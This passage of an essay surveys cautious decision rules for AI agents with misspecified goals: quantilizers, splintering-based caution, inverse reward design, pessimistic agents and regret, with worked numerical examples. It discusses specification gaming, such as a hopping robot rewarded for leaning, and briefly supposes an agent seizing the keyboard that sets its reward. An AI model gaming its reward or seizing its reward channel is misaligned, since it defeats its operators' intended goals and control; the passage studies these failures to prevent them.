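A cautious agent could instead limit how far it departs from ordinary behaviour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's design for doing this, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution of actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. A school could hire in the same way by choosing at random from the top-scoring tenth of applicants on a test, instead of taking the top scorer, who is the most likely to have gamed it.

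The guarantee holds because a quantilizer chooses any action at most $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does. If hidden costs are never negative, its expected hidden cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. For example, if the base distribution is people's actions and their average hidden cost is 0.01, the average for a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 0.1.

A quantilizer still needs a score for L to rank it, but a mistake in the score matters less. Suppose people in this situation choose L 5% of the time and K otherwise, and the agent sets $u$ at 0.9 when it is really 0. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses L every time and loses 0.04 compared with K. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top 10%, half of which is L, so it chooses L half the time and loses 0.02 on average. It would never choose L if people never did.

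Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee holds when the part of an action's value that the score leaves out can be very bad but can't be very good. Suppose instead that a tenth of people's actions have a hidden cost of 1 and another tenth have a hidden benefit of 1, so the average is zero. If the harmful tenth have the best scores, a 0.1-quantilizer will choose only from those. Carey proves that if hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution gives any guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, a less formal account of the same results, adds that actions with far-reaching effects may well have hidden costs and benefits of this kind. Plans like L probably do too, because research can turn out much better or much worse than anyone foresaw.

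Carey also ran experiments on three video-game and simulated-robot tasks where the stated reward was misleading. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel a long way without falling over. On all three tasks, quantilizers did better by the true measure than agents trained to maximise the stated reward. A fair comparison must also include plain imitation. A quantilizer with $q$ at 0.01 did substantially better than imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball task.

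According to MIRI, a quantilizer also depends heavily on its base distribution and behaves poorly in repeated games. The guarantee weakens quickly when an agent makes many separate choices. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes ten choices in a row can be up to ten billion times as likely as the base distribution to produce a particular sequence of actions.

### Deciding when to be cautious

Armstrong has criticised both pessimists and quantilizers for having no good measure of when to become more careful. Designers have to choose $\beta$ or $q$ without guidance on how careful the agent should be. The criticism is slightly unfair to Cohen and Hutter's agent, which becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates and its likely models come to agree. But Cohen and Hutter's theory doesn't determine whether $\beta$ should be 0.95 or 0.99995.

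Armstrong proposes that the agent become more cautious the more its goal splinters. Inverse reward design is similar, as he acknowledges, but it assumes one true reward that the agent doesn't know, whereas Armstrong starts with a known reward whose features have become ambiguous. He also suggests giving the agent broad requirements, such as preventing slavery, and having it interpret them more strictly the more the world differs from its training.

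For example, suppose three natural extensions of the goal value the outcome of L at 0, 0.45 and 0.9. Their average is 0.45 and the worst case is 0. A designer could measure the degree of splintering by a number $s$ between 0 and 1 and set

$$u = (1-s) \times 0.45 + s \times 0$$

The agent would then choose L if $s$ were below about 0.70. This is better than being equally cautious everywhere, because the agent can act normally when all the extensions agree. But someone still has to decide how much disagreement should correspond to $s = 0.70$, so part of the problem of choosing $\beta$ or $q$ remains.

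Splintering is also a good reason to ask a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be essential for handling badly specified goals, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) made questions part of the method. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions with cautious planning. Because questions take up people's time, Armstrong recommends asking only when several extensions of the goal are possible.

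Asking people what they want helps if they have a preference they haven't spelled out. Armstrong distinguishes this from cases where their preferences are not settled at all. For example, people may have no answer to whether a radically new kind of mind counts as happy. They can still decide, but the agent shouldn't treat their decision as a preference they already had.

If there is nobody to ask, the agent could take an option it can reverse. This requires judging which changes matter. Krakovna and colleagues' work on side effects includes one test where a vase on a conveyor belt is about to fall off, and another where a plate of sushi is on its way to a diner. The agent should rescue the vase and leave the sushi alone, although smashing a vase and eating sushi are both irreversible. Armstrong argues that an agent can't get both cases right without some idea of what vases and sushi mean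 to people. DiGiovanni doubts that even very modest steps are safe in this sense. Money that someone saves for later might have paid for something valuable that couldn't wait.

Even if an agent can undo everything an experiment did to the laboratory, it may not be able to undo the change in its own concepts. It could keep a copy of its old model, but going back to that model would mean giving up what it had learned.

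### Surprises the rules can't see

An agent that plans for the worst case can only plan for cases it has considered. The robot in the harder versions of Lavaland had no feature for lava, but lava produced unusual readings on its 50 sensors. If lava had looked exactly like dirt to those sensors, every possible reward function would have given the two the same value, and the robot would have driven into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that if the robot described terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, simple weighted sums of those amounts probably couldn't express what Alice wanted, and the method would not work well.

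The range from 0 to 0.9 has the same limitation. An agent that has never thought of an outcome worse than 0 will set the bottom of the range at 0, even if the real outcome is worth −5. L would then score −0.94, far below the supposed worst case of 0.56.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem goes further because it covers events that designers can't describe. But it requires the agent to have a model that can detect the event, and it assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. A class of models as broad as AIXI's can satisfy this assumption, but nobody can run an agent that uses it. With a narrower class, the true world may be missing, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

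The quantilizer does best here. Its bound depends only on how often people take each action, so it covers harms that neither the agent nor its designers can describe. But the bound compares the quantilizer with people acting in the same situation, so examples of human behaviour that designers collected before some change in the world may no longer show how much harm an action does.

Triggers based on splintering can't catch every surprise either, since the versions of a goal may agree only because they all leave out the same feature. The agent will then be least cautious about some of the plans that need the most caution. Armstrong replies that detection is a matter of degree and that he wants agents to handle ambiguous situations better, not perfectly. That is a reasonable aim, but it means these triggers can only supplement other precautions.

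### Caution and learning

Strict caution can also prevent the agent from learning $u$. Suppose the agent can ask someone who knows the value, at a loss of 0.02, and then choose the better plan. If $u$ is 0, it chooses K and gets 0.58. If $u$ is 0.9, it chooses L and gets 0.81.

| Rule | K | L | Ask first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.81 | None of the three is better than another |
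| Worst case | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 | K |
| Smallest possible regret | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Ask first |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent never asks, however small the loss from asking, because in the worst case the answer only confirms that K was the better plan. The rule that keeps the whole range allows the agent to ask but gives it no reason to. The last rule uses *regret*, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available one. It favours asking because asking can never lose more than 0.02. Its weakness is that it depends on the top of the range, and the agent knows as little about the best surprises as about the worst.

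The problem grows when the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. Suppose it will choose 100 times and will learn $u$ by choosing L once. If $u$ is 0, trying L and then returning to K gives a total of 59.96, compared with 60 for always choosing K. If $u$ is 0.9, the agent can stay with L and get 83. A worst-case agent gives up a possible gain of 23 to avoid a possible loss of 0.04. Defenders of best guesses make a similar practical argument against DiGiovanni, saying that agents who act on best guesses do better than agents who respect incomparability. In *The Learning Trap*, dan.pandori (2026) set out to test that claim by simulating both kinds of agent.

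Cohen and Hutter's agent can learn from what a mentor tries, but this moves the risk to the mentor. With a high enough $\beta$, the agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. So if the mentor always avoids L, the agent will probably avoid it too and learn nothing about $u$. Quantilizers have a similar limit because they can only choose actions with nonzero probability under the base distribution.

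Sometimes this reluctance to learn is useful. In an informal argument, Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent that isn't sure whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on the number someone types at a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimist that takes both possibilities seriously would leave it alone, because seizing it would earn very little reward if the reward depends on the operators' satisfaction.

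No rule can be safe and also guarantee that the agent will learn everything useful. Cohen and Hutter cite their earlier proof that safe behaviour is incompatible with *asymptotic optimality*, the property of eventually doing as well as possible in every environment the agent considers. An agent that must discover every good option has to try the ones that might be traps. In the example with 100 choices, trying L is a good bet because the agent can lose only 0.04 and can always go back to K. If L destroyed the agent, as lava would destroy the robot, it couldn't make the other 99 choices. To tell these situations apart, the agent needs a lower bound on the outcome's value, and its current model can't provide one for an outcome it can't represent.
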